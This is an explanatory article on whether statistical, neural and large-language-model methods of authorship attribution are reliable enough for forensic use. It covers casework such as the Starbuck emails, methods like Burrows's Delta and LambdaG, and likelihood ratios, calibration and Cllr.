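# Is machine-learning authorship attribution reliable enough for courts and criminal investigations?

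## What does a forensic authorship question ask?

Forensic authorship analysis means examining a text's language to establish who wrote it, when the answer matters to a court or a criminal investigation. Investigators turn to it when handwriting, paper or computer records do not settle who wrote a text, such as an unsigned threat, a confession that the accused denies having made, or messages from a dead person's phone. Linguists have published work of this kind since the 1960s, at first using close reading and hand counts, and later using computer programs that measure style. Many of those programs now use machine learning, which means they learn from examples what separates one writer from another. Some use large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

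Jamie Starbuck, a British man, murdered his wife Debbie in April 2010 and left the country within a month. The NZ Herald reported that he travelled the world for the next 31 months and wrote to her family from her email account, so that they believed she was alive and enjoying the trip. Debbie used many semicolons in her emails and Jamie used few. According to Roemling and Grieve (2024), in *Forensic Authorship Analysis*, he imitated her habit but overdid it, using far more semicolons in the emails he sent in her name than she ever had. He also put them in the grammatical positions where he himself would have used them, and her pattern was different. A semicolon can join two full sentences or separate the items of a long list, for example, and writers differ in which uses they prefer.

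The linguists Tim Grant and Jack Grieve worked on the case and concluded that Jamie was the writer. Debbie was dead before the emails were sent. Police found a confession on Jamie's laptop, and he admitted the murder, as LCCSA's *Killer* (2013) records. Casework often lacks this kind of confirmation.

### Attribution and verification

The emails from Debbie's account are the questioned text, meaning the text whose author is in doubt. The emails that each spouse undoubtedly wrote are the known texts, which are used for comparison. Deciding between Jamie and Debbie is a small example of authorship attribution, which means choosing the writer of a questioned text from a list of candidates or naming the writer without such a list. If nobody else could have written from that account, the two form a closed set, in which the true writer must be one of the candidates. In an open set, the writer may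 be someone else.

In a closed set, the analyst only has to say who fits best from a fixed list of candidates. If the true writer isn't on the list, somebody will still fit best, and that person is innocent. The language of the texts can't show that the list is complete, so the police have to show it with evidence about who had the phone or the password. Grant points out in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022) that the linguist can then give the conditional opinion that, of these people, the evidence is strongest for A.

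In authorship verification, the analyst has known texts by one particular person, A, and a questioned text by an unknown writer, U, and must decide whether A = U (the notation is from Zeng and Nini's 2026 paper, *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*). One of Grant's early cases was of this type. In August 2004, London's anti-terrorism police were holding Dhiren Barot and had forty hours left to prove that he had written a certain document or release him. Grant and three colleagues compared the 12,000-word document with a small selection of Barot's known writings.

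Grant considers verification harder than choosing from a list of candidates. Any two texts differ somewhat. With several candidates, the analyst can rank them by how much their writing differs from the questioned text. If there is only one, the analyst needs a threshold beyond which the difference is too great for a single writer, and there is no principled way to set it. The known texts also have to represent everything the candidate might have written. Grant calls this an assumption "without foundation", though a larger and more varied collection strengthens it. The hardest case is comparing one known text with one questioned text.

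How often each kind of question comes up is uncertain, since in 2022 Grant knew of no comprehensive survey of casework. But an investigator usually has a message, a suspect, and a large, ill-defined group of other people who could have sent it, so the question tends towards open-set verification. Wang (2026), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, likewise treats verification as the natural form of the question when only some of the possible writers are known. Systems built for open sets need extra answers, such as "none of the candidates" or "undecidable".

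Forensic texts are also usually much shorter than the Barot document. Grant reports that the criminal texts Germany's federal police examined between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248 words, and that most were shorter than 200. Standard methods start to become less reliable below about 500 words.

Some authorship questions are not worth asking. Wang says an analyst must first check whether each text has a single author, whether there is enough of both the known and the questioned writing, whether the two are roughly alike in topic, genre and date, and whether another person or a language model has edited either. Even in ordinary casework, a text may have more than one author. Grant considers a single writer a fair assumption for a sexually explicit message, but less so for a commercial extortion letter.

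### Idiolect and its critics

All of this depends on people having recognisable habits of language. Linguists call one person's habits an idiolect. In *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, Mikros (2025) explains that authorship analysis assumes both that idiolects differ from person to person and that each is stable enough to recur in the same person's other texts. An analyst needs distinctive habits to tell two writers apart and stable ones to connect two texts by the same writer.

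The usual statement of the first assumption comes from the linguist Malcolm Coulthard, who wrote in 2004 that "every native speaker has their own distinct and individual version of the language". He argues that hardly any word belongs to one person, but the combination of choices someone makes in a text may be theirs alone. Mikros illustrates this with Theodore Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", who killed and maimed people with bombs and in 1995 got two newspapers to print his manifesto by threatening more violence. Twelve items, among them "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", linked the manifesto to Kaczynski's other writings. The items are familiar to everyone, but the claim is that very few people use all twelve.

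If half of all writers used each of the twelve items, and using one had no bearing on using another, one writer in 4,096 would use the whole set (one half to the twelfth power). But that independence is doubtful. Someone who writes "presumably" is probably also the sort of person who writes "clearly", since both belong to argumentative prose, and the more the items occur together, the less each new one adds. Finding out how rare the combination is therefore requires counting how many other people use it. Johnson and Wright (2014), in *Identifying idiolect in forensic authorship attribution*, recount that Coulthard thought a writer's linguistic "impressions" should be usable like a signature, but rejected the comparison with DNA because it would require massive databanks of representative samples.

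Coulthard's argument also doesn't explain why people differ in this way. The linguist Andrea Nini proposed an explanation in 2023, which Mikros summarises. On Nini's account, people have to handle language so fast that they store and reuse it in chunks instead of building sentences one word at a time. These chunks can be clusters of letters, parts of words, whole phrases or sentence patterns with open slots. Each use strengthens a chunk, and once it is strong enough, the person produces it automatically. The chunks a person produces automatically make up their grammar at that moment. This grammar varies from person to person because no two people have heard and said the same things.

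Formally, a person's idiolect is a series of grammars, one for each point in time. This definition gives a reason to expect a person's language to be individual, but it weakens the case that it stays stable, because a letter from 2010 and a letter from 2025 come from different grammars. Wang notes that Nini accepts the comparison with a fingerprint only within a specific period.

Critics doubt that anyone has shown idiolects to exist in the sense courts would need. Shim, in *Forensic Linguistics* (2022), a critique in an American law journal, argues that the idea of a unique personal language is a forensic theory more than a linguistic one. Experts then added computer statistics, which in Shim's view made the idea look empirically rigorous without settling whether it was true. Linguists disagree about the basics. William Labov held that people learning a language aim at the pattern of their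 community, which leaves individual differences too small to matter. Others treat the individual's language as primary and the community's language as a grouping of idiolects.

Grieve, of the Starbuck case, has an objection that is harder to answer because it accepts that the methods work. According to Wang, Grieve argues that they detect register, the variety of language that suits a situation. On this view, the methods can tell two columnists on the same newspaper apart mainly because the two have settled on slightly different registers. If that is right, a ransom note written by one of those columnists might look like somebody else's work.

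There is now a good deal of evidence on both assumptions, and it supports the first better than the second. *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary* (2021) reported consistent individual variation in online texts as short as 100 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) modelled 40,000 writers of Reddit comments, books, mailing-list emails and Wikipedia contributions. Each model could assign its writer between one and seven styles, and the researchers kept the number that best predicted further writing by the same person. A single style was best in only 21% of the models, two to four styles in 61%, and five or more in 18%. Allowing for several styles also made the right author easier to find, which suggests that the extra styles were not just noise. People do seem to have consistent habits, but most have more than one set of them,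 so a suspect's work emails may be a poor guide to how that person writes threats.

Grant replies to the sceptics that an analyst need not always claim as much as Coulthard did, since Coulthard's claim is about every speaker. To decide between Jamie and Debbie, an analyst only needs the two to differ, and their known emails show directly whether they do. This is a good reply for the Starbuck case but a much weaker one for open-set verification. There the analyst is comparing the suspect with people whose writing nobody has collected, and still needs to know how many of them share the suspect's habits.

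### Close reading and stylometry

In *The Starbuck Case*, Grant and Grieve (2022) distinguish two ways of finding a writer's habits. In the stylistic approach, a linguist reads the texts closely and draws up a list of features for that case alone, such as the grammatical contexts in which a couple used semicolons. Stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style, tends to start from features the analyst chose beforehand. These are typically the rates of function words (common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but", which depend little on topic) and of n-grams (runs of n characters or words). Machine-learning systems developed from stylometry.

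On the semicolon count alone, Starbuck's forgeries were closer to Debbie's emails than to his own, and someone had to examine the grammar to detect them. A serious stylometric analysis would also use other features, such as function words, which are harder to fake because writers barely notice them. Close reading has a different weakness, because a linguist who chooses the features after reading the case can unintentionally choose ones that suit the expected answer. Grant and Grieve addressed this by dividing the work, so that Grieve did the analysis on a restricted flow of texts and Grant wrote the expert report. They think such measures reduce the bias but may never remove it.

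Stylometry had a famous success in 2013. An anonymous tip had linked *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith, to the Harry Potter author J. K. Rowling, and the computer scientist Patrick Juola tested the tip. *Error Treatment in Forensic Authorship Attribution*, a set of his lecture slides from about 2015, outlines the procedure. He collected books by distractor authors, who served as alternatives to Rowling. Software turned each text into a long list of measurements, and Juola ranked the authors by how closely their measurements matched the novel's. He repeated the comparison with different kinds of features, including characters, words and phrases. Four tests gave similar results, which correctly pointed to Rowling.

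The slides also quantify the value of agreement between tests. If one test is wrong 30% of the time, two independent tests are both wrong 9% of the time and three are all wrong 2.7% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the tests in the Rowling case were hardly independent. They all used the same book, and the character sequences come from the same words, so a quirk that misleads one test may well mislead another.

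The Rowling case was also an easy test in two respects. First, the tip had already supplied her name, so Juola's software only had to show whether she fitted better than the other authors he had picked, not find her among all living novelists. If the real writer had been someone outside that set, one of the candidates would still have come first. Second, the questioned text was a whole novel, hundreds of times longer than the German police's average text, and there was plenty more of Rowling's fiction to compare it with. One correct answer is also not enough to establish an error rate.

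### False positives, false negatives and no answer

In verification, a false positive is a finding that a person wrote a text when they did not, and a false negative is a finding that they did not write it when they did. The analyst may also report that the evidence is inconclusive. For example, Zeng and Nini use a score on which values around zero favour neither answer.

Inconclusive results make error rates harder to interpret. Grant reports that in 2016 the US president's science advisers asked for two figures on any forensic matching method. These were the false positive rate, which is how often it declares a match between samples from different sources, and its sensitivity, which is how often it declares a match between samples from the same source. Suppose a system compares 100 pairs of texts, each pair by one writer, and reports 80 matches, 5 exclusions and 15 inconclusive results.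 Its sensitivity is 80%, but its false negative rate is 5% rather than 20%. A developer can lower both the false positive and false negative rates by having the system answer less often, so a low error rate means little unless we also know how many cases got an answer.

A false positive can lead to a suspect being searched, arrested or convicted over somebody else's words. Britain hanged Timothy Evans in 1950 for the murder of his daughter and posthumously pardoned him in 1966. Evans had apparently confessed, but the linguist Jan Svartvik later found grounds to think that the incriminating parts of his statements were more likely worded by a police officer. No authorship analyst caused his death, but the case shows what can happen when a court attributes a text to the wrong person.

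A false negative usually harms the victims and the public, because a guilty writer goes free. But whether an error is a false positive or a false negative depends on whose authorship is in question. If the linguists in the Starbuck case had decided that Debbie wrote the emails, that would have been a false positive about her, and it would have helped her murderer.

An inconclusive answer hurts whoever needed a definite one. In the Barot investigation, the police would have had to release Barot if they could not prove that he had written the document. Grant writes that the wish to help is a significant source of bias in experts, and that the analysis in that case, which had no validated method and no protocol planned in advance, fell far short of what forensic science now expects. An expert who gives in to such pressure shifts the risk from the police to the suspect, as does a program that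 must always name someone.

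## How do machine-learning systems compare or name authors?

A program must always name one of the candidates unless its calculation allows it to reject all of them. Systems also differ in how much an opposing expert could check afterwards, which probably matters as much to a court.

### Counted features

The oldest approach is to count features of a text, such as words per sentence or how often particular words appear. Its best-known success concerns the Federalist Papers, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written the same twelve. Sentence length could not distinguish them, because their undisputed essays average 34.59 and 34.55 words per sentence (Laramée, 2018). In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often each man used common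 words such as "may", "also" and "an", and concluded that Madison had written all twelve.

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows published a simple, general method of this kind, now called Burrows's Delta. It compares the questioned text with known texts by each candidate. The program finds the most frequent words in the whole collection, usually between 50 and 500 of them according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026), and calculates how often each text uses each word. It then converts each rate into a z-score, which is its distance from the collection's average, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between texts). A candidate's Delta is the average difference between their z-scores and those of the questioned text, ignoring whether each difference is positive or negative. The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely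 author.

An invented example with three function words and two candidates, Anna and Ben, shows the steps. The figures are uses per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| | "the" | "of" | "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the collection | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Questioned text | 70 (+1.0) | 25 (−1.0) | 8 (+1.5) |
| Anna's known texts | 62 (+0.2) | 27 (−0.6) | 8 (+1.5) |
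| Ben's known texts | 69 (+0.9) | 28 (−0.4) | 3 (−1.0) |

Anna's z-scores differ from those of the questioned text by 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so her Delta is 1.2 ÷ 3 = 0.40. Ben's differ by 0.1, 0.6 and 2.5, so his is 3.2 ÷ 3 = 1.07. The program names Anna, whose Delta is lower. If it had added up the raw differences instead, it would have named Ben, whose total is 9 to Anna's 10, because "the" is so common that Anna's gap of 8 on that word makes up most of her total. Z-scores prevent this. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* explains that they gave all 150 words in Burrows's set equal weight despite their very different frequencies.

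An outsider can check all of this with a spreadsheet. In the example, the result depends almost entirely on "but", and Ben's or Anna's lawyer could look up every "but" in the texts. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) provides a way to split any Delta distance into the contributions of single words. With 150 words instead of three, one word rarely decides the outcome. Mikros cites 2017 research suggesting that authors differ more in their overall pattern of high and low rates than in the size of any one deviation.

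The arithmetic can't show whether the analyst made the right choices beforehand. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, a 2026 stylometric study, removed pronouns and words that appeared in too few of the texts. Both steps are reasonable, but another analyst might skip them. The choice of comparison texts also affects the result. If use of "but" had varied more across the collection, with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 2, Ben's Delta would have fallen from 1.07 to 0.57, even though his and Anna's writing stayed the same. Delta also only ranks the candidates, so one of them always comes first, even if none of them wrote the text.

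N-gram tracing looks for shared sequences instead of similar rates. Zeng and Nini apply it to runs of nine characters, including spaces, such as "as I said". The program lists the different runs in the questioned text and in the known texts, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by the length of the shorter list to get a score called the Simpson coefficient. If the questioned text has 2,000 different runs and 500 of them also occur in a larger set of known texts, the score is 0.25. An outsider can read the 500 shared runs. But an analyst can't tell from the score alone whether 0.25 is high, because a large enough collection of anyone's writing will share many runs with the questioned text. To judge the score, the analyst needs scores from other pairs of texts, some by the same writer and some by different writers.

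The impostors method, which Koppel and Winter published in 2014, tests whether a suspect's known texts are closer to the questioned text than texts by other writers, the "impostors", are. The program repeats the comparison many times, using a different random subset of the features each time. If the suspect comes first in 22 of 25 rounds, the resemblance doesn't depend on a few shared quirks, because the program will have left those out of many rounds. If the suspect comes first in only 4 rounds, several impostors fit about as well, and the program can reject the suspect. This ability to reject a suspect makes the method suitable for verification. Zeng and Nini use a variant that gives priority to the impostors most similar to the suspect, which makes the test harder to pass. It runs 25 rounds with 300 features and 100 impostors, and its score depends on the suspect's rank in each round.

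The method's accuracy depends heavily on which texts serve as impostors. *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that Oren Halvani ran on chat logs in 2021. The method was 92% accurate when the impostor texts were other chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54%, hardly better than chance, when they were business emails or academic articles. This is probably because a suspect's chat messages resemble a questioned chat message more than a business email does, even if the suspect didn't write the questioned message.

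The features can also be hard to interpret. Koppel and Winter used runs of four characters. Nini and colleagues give the example of "f th", which occurs in "if the" and "of the" but also in "grief therapy". An expert could testify that this sequence helped link two texts without knowing whether it reflects the writer's grammar or the subject of the texts.

### LambdaG

LambdaG, which Nini and colleagues developed, compares habits of grammar. It needs the questioned text, the suspect's known texts and a reference set of texts by many other people. To keep the topic out of the comparison, a program called POSNoise first replaces most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels, while keeping function words and punctuation. For example, "If they actually censor anything is another question" becomes "If they ADVERB VERB anything is another NOUN".

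The software then builds a grammar model from the suspect's masked texts. This is an n-gram model, which gives the probability of each token (a word, label or punctuation mark) based on up to nine tokens before it. Few ten-token sequences recur in a small sample, so the model uses shorter ones when necessary. It also reserves a little probability for sequences missing from the suspect's sample, so that a single new phrase in the questioned text doesn't rule out the suspect. The software builds another 100 models in the same way from the reference set. Each uses as many randomly selected sentences as the suspect's known texts contain, so that the models don't differ merely because some were built from more text.

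The score, written λ_G, compares how well the two kinds of model predict the questioned text:

λ_G = Σₖ (1/r) Σⱼ log [ P(tₖ | preceding tokens; G_A) ÷ P(tₖ | preceding tokens; Gⱼ) ]

In this formula, tₖ is the k-th token of the questioned text, G_A is the suspect's grammar model, and Gⱼ is one of the r reference models (r = 100). For each token, the software divides the probability under the suspect's model by the probability under each reference model and takes the logarithm of each ratio. It averages these logarithms, then adds up the averages for all the tokens.

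Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentence opens with "as a NOUN" followed by a comma. If the suspect's model gives the comma a probability of 0.40 and the reference models give it 0.10, the ratio is 4 and the comma adds 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) to the score. The word "the" after "of" then has a probability of 0.30 under the suspect's model and 0.33 under the reference models. It subtracts only about 0.1, because nearly everyone writes "of the". A later semicolon has a probability of 0.01 under the suspect's model and 0.04 under the reference models, which subtracts 1.39. The three tokens total about −0.1, so they hardly favour either side.

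Because the score is a sum, the analyst can see which phrases contributed most to it. The software ranks the sentences and shades the tokens that contributed most. Nini and colleagues used the shading to examine a post from a question-and-answer website. They found "as a NOUN," at the start of a sentence in both the questioned and the known text, though it was rare in the reference texts. Another strong sequence, "ADJECTIVE NOUN with NOUN" before a full stop, occurred in only one other writer's posts, and "you're looking for" occurred in only four others'. They conclude that the three together identify this writer uniquely. That is true within their collection, but they looked for rare phrases among those the software had already highlighted, and the collection has just 189 users. In a population of a million, many people might use all three.

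The shading could also mislead a jury. In the published examples, a token is shaded red when its contribution is well above the average for the questioned text. A text by somebody else would therefore have red phrases too, while phrases that suggest the suspect isn't the author stay unmarked. A defence expert should also ask for the tokens with the most negative contributions, which the same calculation provides.

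The analyst then converts the raw total into a likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable it is if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did. To make this conversion, the analyst scores many pairs of texts whose authorship is known. A ratio near 1 is inconclusive, so LambdaG doesn't have to accept or reject the suspect as the author.

In *idiolect*, Nini (2026) provides free software for LambdaG, n-gram tracing and the impostors method, and points out that open code lets opposing experts repeat an analysis and examine every step. They would also need the same reference texts. Even then, two runs of LambdaG can differ slightly because it chooses sentences at random. Nini and colleagues ran each analysis five times and averaged the results, and found that accuracy on most collections became stable with about 30 reference models.

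### Neural embeddings

Neural networks learn from examples which features of a text to use, whereas in the methods above a person decides what to count. They turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. AdHominem builds its embedding in stages, from characters to words, sentences and finally the whole document. LUAR and STAR use transformers, the type of network also used in large language models. LUAR turns 16 short passages of 32 tokens each from a person's writing into a list of 512 numbers. Nini and colleagues tested a version of LUAR trained on more than 300 million comments by a million Reddit users.

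The training is contrastive: the network learns from pairs of texts by the same writer and pairs by different writers. When Nini and colleagues retrained LUAR for masked texts, they assigned each pair a penalty. For two texts by the same person, the penalty is the distance between their embeddings. For texts by different people, it is 2 minus the distance, or zero if the distance is at least 2. So two texts at a distance of 0.8 incur a penalty of 0.8 if one person wrote both and 1.2 if two people did. The training program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty, which pulls each writer's texts together and pushes different writers' texts apart.

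No one can say what the 37th number in an embedding stands for, because training rewards only the right distances between embeddings and never requires a particular number to track commas or sentence length. With straight-line distance, for instance, rotating all the points together could change every number in every embedding without changing any of the distances. A habit such as leaving out apostrophes may slightly affect hundreds of the numbers, which many other habits also affect.

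The analyst still has to choose a threshold to decide from the distance whether the same person wrote both texts. Nini and colleagues used the median distance in their training pairs, which is reasonable because exactly half of those pairs were by a single writer. They then converted each distance to a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 at the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and two texts are 0.4 apart, the score is 0.75. This means only that the distance is half the threshold, not that there is a 75% chance that the same person wrote both texts.

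An outsider can rerun a published model such as LUAR with a few words changed and see how the distance changes. AdHominem also has attention weights, which show which parts of the text the network weighted most heavily but not how it used them. Neither method comes close to explaining a result. Zeng and Nini found that n-gram tracing, LUAR and STAR were sometimes better at rejecting AI-written imitations than ordinary texts by other people. They had a plausible explanation for n-gram tracing, that the imitations repeated fewer phrases, but could only suggest that LUAR and STAR might have detected signs of machine writing.

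### Large language models

The simplest way to use a large language model is to give it two texts and ask whether the same person wrote them. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, tried four versions of this question. The least detailed asked only for a verdict, while the most detailed told the model to ignore the topic and consider features such as punctuation, rare words and misspellings. In one example, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 two film reviews by the same person. Its answer was correct with the most detailed prompt but wrong with the other three.

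The model also wrote out its reasons, which Huang and colleagues see as an advantage over earlier neural networks. But the reasons in their own example are poor. With the barest prompt, GPT-4 mixed up the two reviews and described the one about a teen comedy as a review of a horror film. With another prompt, it said only the first review used brackets, though the second has two pairs. Even when its verdict was correct, it cited "occasional ellipses" that appear in neither review. An opposing expert can check such claims against the texts, but that doesn't test the method, because even a true claim may not be what led the model to its answer.

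Huang and colleagues also had models choose a blog post's author from ten candidates. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, got 37% right with the barest prompt and 87% with the most detailed. They tested only about 30 posts for each prompt, and the results did not hold up well in another study. In *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024) prompted GPT-4 Turbo in a similar way, with 100 tests on each type of text. It got 62% right on blogs and 34% on film reviews. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was less accurate on the blogs but twice as accurate on the reviews.

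These models are now far out of date. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), language models correctly picked the author of a scientific paper from a few candidates 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. This is a different task, since a scientist's ideas may identify the author even if the style doesn't.

Hu and colleagues improved on asking a language model to name the author by using the probabilities it assigns to the next token. They gave the model a sample of one candidate's writing, followed by the sentence "Here is the text from the same author:" and the questioned text. They then added up the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the questioned text's tokens, and did the same for every other candidate. The candidate whose sample makes the questioned text most probable is the most likely author. With Llama-3-70B, a model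 that anyone can download, this method was right in about 85% of tests with ten candidates, a strong result in 2024, and in 76% of tests with 50 candidates.

In one worked example, a film review has a log probability of −958.41 after the first candidate's sample and −964.51 after the second's. If these are natural logarithms, the gap of 6.1 means the review is about 450 times more probable after the first sample. If one of the two must be the writer and both were equally likely beforehand, the first has a 99.8% chance of being the author. If gaps of that size are typical, the method must often be too confident, since it picks the wrong person in roughly one test in seven. The candidates' percentages must also add up to 100, so the method, like Delta, can't reject them all. LambdaG also compares probabilities, but it compares the suspect with a reference population and doesn't need a list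 of other candidates.

A language model may also be able to name a writer without any known texts. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no candidates, writing samples or web access, and asked who had written it. The prompt required a list of observations with quotations, then an argument, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a name. It told the model to give its best answer even when unsure, so an answer in this format always names somebody. The best model named the right person for more than half of a large set of anonymous peer reviews. An analyst using Delta or LambdaG has the known texts, but this model could only have drawn on its training data, which outsiders can't search. The accused person could not find out which texts the model had relied on, or whether somebody else had written them.

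An expert who wanted to challenge the result would face different problems with each approach:

| | Transparency | Data needed | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted features | High. Anyone can recompute the score and see what each feature added, though short runs of characters are hard to interpret. | Known texts by each candidate. The impostors method also needs texts of the same genre by other people. | Exact for Delta and n-gram tracing. The impostors method varies a little because it picks features at random. |
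| LambdaG | High. The score splits into contributions from single tokens. | The suspect's known texts, a reference set by many writers, and pairs of known authorship for the conversion to a likelihood ratio. | Close, with small differences from the random choice of reference sentences. |
| Neural embeddings | Low. An expert can rerun a published model, but the numbers in an embedding have no stated meaning. | Known texts and pairs for setting the threshold, besides the very large collection behind the original training. | Good with a saved model and fixed settings. Retraining can change the results. |
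| Large language models | Low. Written reasons may be false, and the training data of the leading models is closed. | One sample per candidate for the probability method. None for naming from memory, if the model has taken in enough of the person's writing. | Good for probabilities from a downloaded model. Poor for prompts, where a change of wording can reverse the answer and the provider can withdraw the model. |

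## What does a match say about the person accused?

A system that is right in about 95% of tests can still match a text to someone who is very probably innocent. Suppose a verification system matches 90% of true writers to their texts and wrongly matches 1% of other people. Its developer tests it on 1,000 pairs of texts by the same writer and 1,000 pairs by different writers. The system reports 910 matches, and 900 of them are correct, so a match in this test is right about 99% of the time.

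Investigators then use the system to compare an anonymous letter with the known texts of 1,000 people, one of whom wrote it. On average, it will flag about ten innocent people (1% of 999), and it has a 90% chance of flagging the writer. That is an average of 10.9 matches, 0.9 of them correct, so a flagged person is the writer only about 8% of the time. The figure is this low, with the same error rates as before, because true writers made up half of the test but only a thousandth of the search.

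### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, separates what the system contributes from what was already known:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75%. The prior odds are the odds that the suspect wrote the text before anyone considers the authorship evidence, and the posterior odds are those odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio (LR) is P(E | Hp) ÷ P(E | Hd), where E is the evidence, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect wrote the text, and Hd is the defence's hypothesis that someone else did.

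A match by the system above has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90. The prior odds in the search are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 90 to 999, a probability of about 8%. In the developer's test the prior odds were even, so the same ratio gave 99%.

An inconclusive result also has a likelihood ratio. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of firearms evidence, calculates it by dividing the share of same-source comparisons that are inconclusive by the share of different-source comparisons that are inconclusive. If an authorship system is inconclusive on 15% of same-writer pairs and 30% of different-writer pairs, the ratio is 0.5, which slightly favours the suspect.

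Suppose that one of a company's 200 employees wrote an anonymous letter, and that the language evidence against one of them has a likelihood ratio of 30. If all 200 were equally likely to have written it before considering that evidence, the prior odds are 1 to 199. The posterior odds are then 30 to 199, a probability of about 13%. If door records show that only four employees, including the suspect, were in the building when someone printed the letter, the prior odds are 1 to 3. The posterior odds become 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%, although the language evidence is the same.

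This is why many forensic scientists want the expert to report only the likelihood ratio. Ishihara, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) give two reasons in *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison*. Experts can't calculate the posterior odds because they don't know what the judge or jury believed beforehand, and stating them would overstep their role because those odds concern guilt. The first reason applies in every case, but the second is weaker where authorship and guilt are separate questions, since someone can write a message without committing the crime. An expert who took the door records into account would also risk having the jury count them twice.

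Supporters of the likelihood-ratio framework include the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, according to *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025). Many experts still give categorical conclusions such as "identification". *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* criticises this practice because an "identification" amounts to a posterior probability of 1.

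### The prosecutor's fallacy

If the suspect is one of 200 equally likely employees, a likelihood ratio of 30 means a 13% probability that the suspect wrote the letter. The ratio is easily misread as odds of 30 to 1 that the suspect wrote it, which would be a probability of 97%. This mistake, called the prosecutor's fallacy or the transposed conditional, confuses the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The likelihood ratio equals the odds that the suspect wrote the letter only when the prior odds are even.

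*Forensic Science Activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's official guidance for England and Wales, includes a standard warning that experts can put in their reports. The warning is that strong support for a hypothesis doesn't by itself make it more likely than the alternative, because which one is more likely also depends on all the other evidence.

A defence lawyer can make the opposite mistake by dismissing the letter evidence because it leaves only a 13% probability that the suspect is the author. The analysis raised that probability from 0.5%, which is a useful increase, and the letter evidence and door records together make a strong case.

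### Calibration and Cllr

The arithmetic above works only if a reported ratio of 30 is accurate. Calibration is how closely the strength or confidence a system reports matches how often it is right. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) explains it with weather forecasts. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. If it rains only 60% of the time, the forecaster is overstating the chance.

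For a well-calibrated authorship system, a ratio of 30 is 30 times as common among same-writer pairs as among different-writer pairs, so at most one different-writer pair in 30 should get a ratio of 30 or more. A system can fail this test and still be good at telling writers apart. If a program squared all its ratios, so that 30 became 900, it would rank every pair in the same order but greatly overstate the evidence.

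The usual measure of both abilities is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [ (1/Nₛ) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LRₛ) + (1/N_d) Σ log₂(1 + LR_d) ]

Nₛ is the number of same-writer pairs in the test and N_d the number of different-writer pairs, while LRₛ and LR_d are the ratios the system gave them. Each pair has a cost, which is small if the ratio points strongly the right way and large if it points strongly the wrong way. The formula averages the costs within each group and then averages the two results. A toy test with four comparisons shows how it works:

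| Pair | Truth | Likelihood ratio | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same writer | 30 | log₂(1 + 1/30) = 0.05 |
| 2 | Same writer | 3 | log₂(1 + 1/3) = 0.42 |
| 3 | Different writers | 0.1 | log₂(1 + 0.1) = 0.14 |
| 4 | Different writers | 0.5 | log₂(1 + 0.5) = 0.58 |

The average penalty is 0.23 for the same-writer pairs and 0.36 for the different-writer pairs, so Cllr is 0.30. All four ratios are on the correct side of 1. If the system had given pair 4 a ratio of 2, it would have been mildly wrong about that pair, and Cllr would have been 0.55. If it had given pair 4 a ratio of 10,000, the penalty for that pair would have been 13.29 and Cllr would have been 3.47. Accuracy would not distinguish these two errors, because the system gets three of the four pairs right in either case.

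A perfect system scores 0. A system that always gives a ratio of 1 provides no evidence either way and scores 1, because log₂(1 + 1) = 1. The toy system scores 3.47, so it is much worse than no evidence. A single wrong answer given with complete certainty, meaning an infinite ratio, would make Cllr infinite.

The cost measures how little probability someone would give the truth if they started at even odds and believed whatever the system reported. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) gives this interpretation in more technical terms. After a ratio of 30 for pair 1, that person would give the truth 97%, so the cost is small. After a ratio of 10,000 for pair 4, they would give it about 0.01%, so the cost is large.

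One bad error affects Cllr much less in a larger test. Among 500 different-writer pairs, a single ratio of 10,000 adds only about 0.013, although it would be just as harmful to the person it incriminated. An expert should therefore disclose the most misleading ratios as well as the average. In *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) point out that Cllr also treats errors in both directions alike. A criminal court may consider false incrimination worse. The researchers reviewed 136 publications on automated systems across forensic science and could not establish what counts as a good Cllr, because results depended so much on the data.

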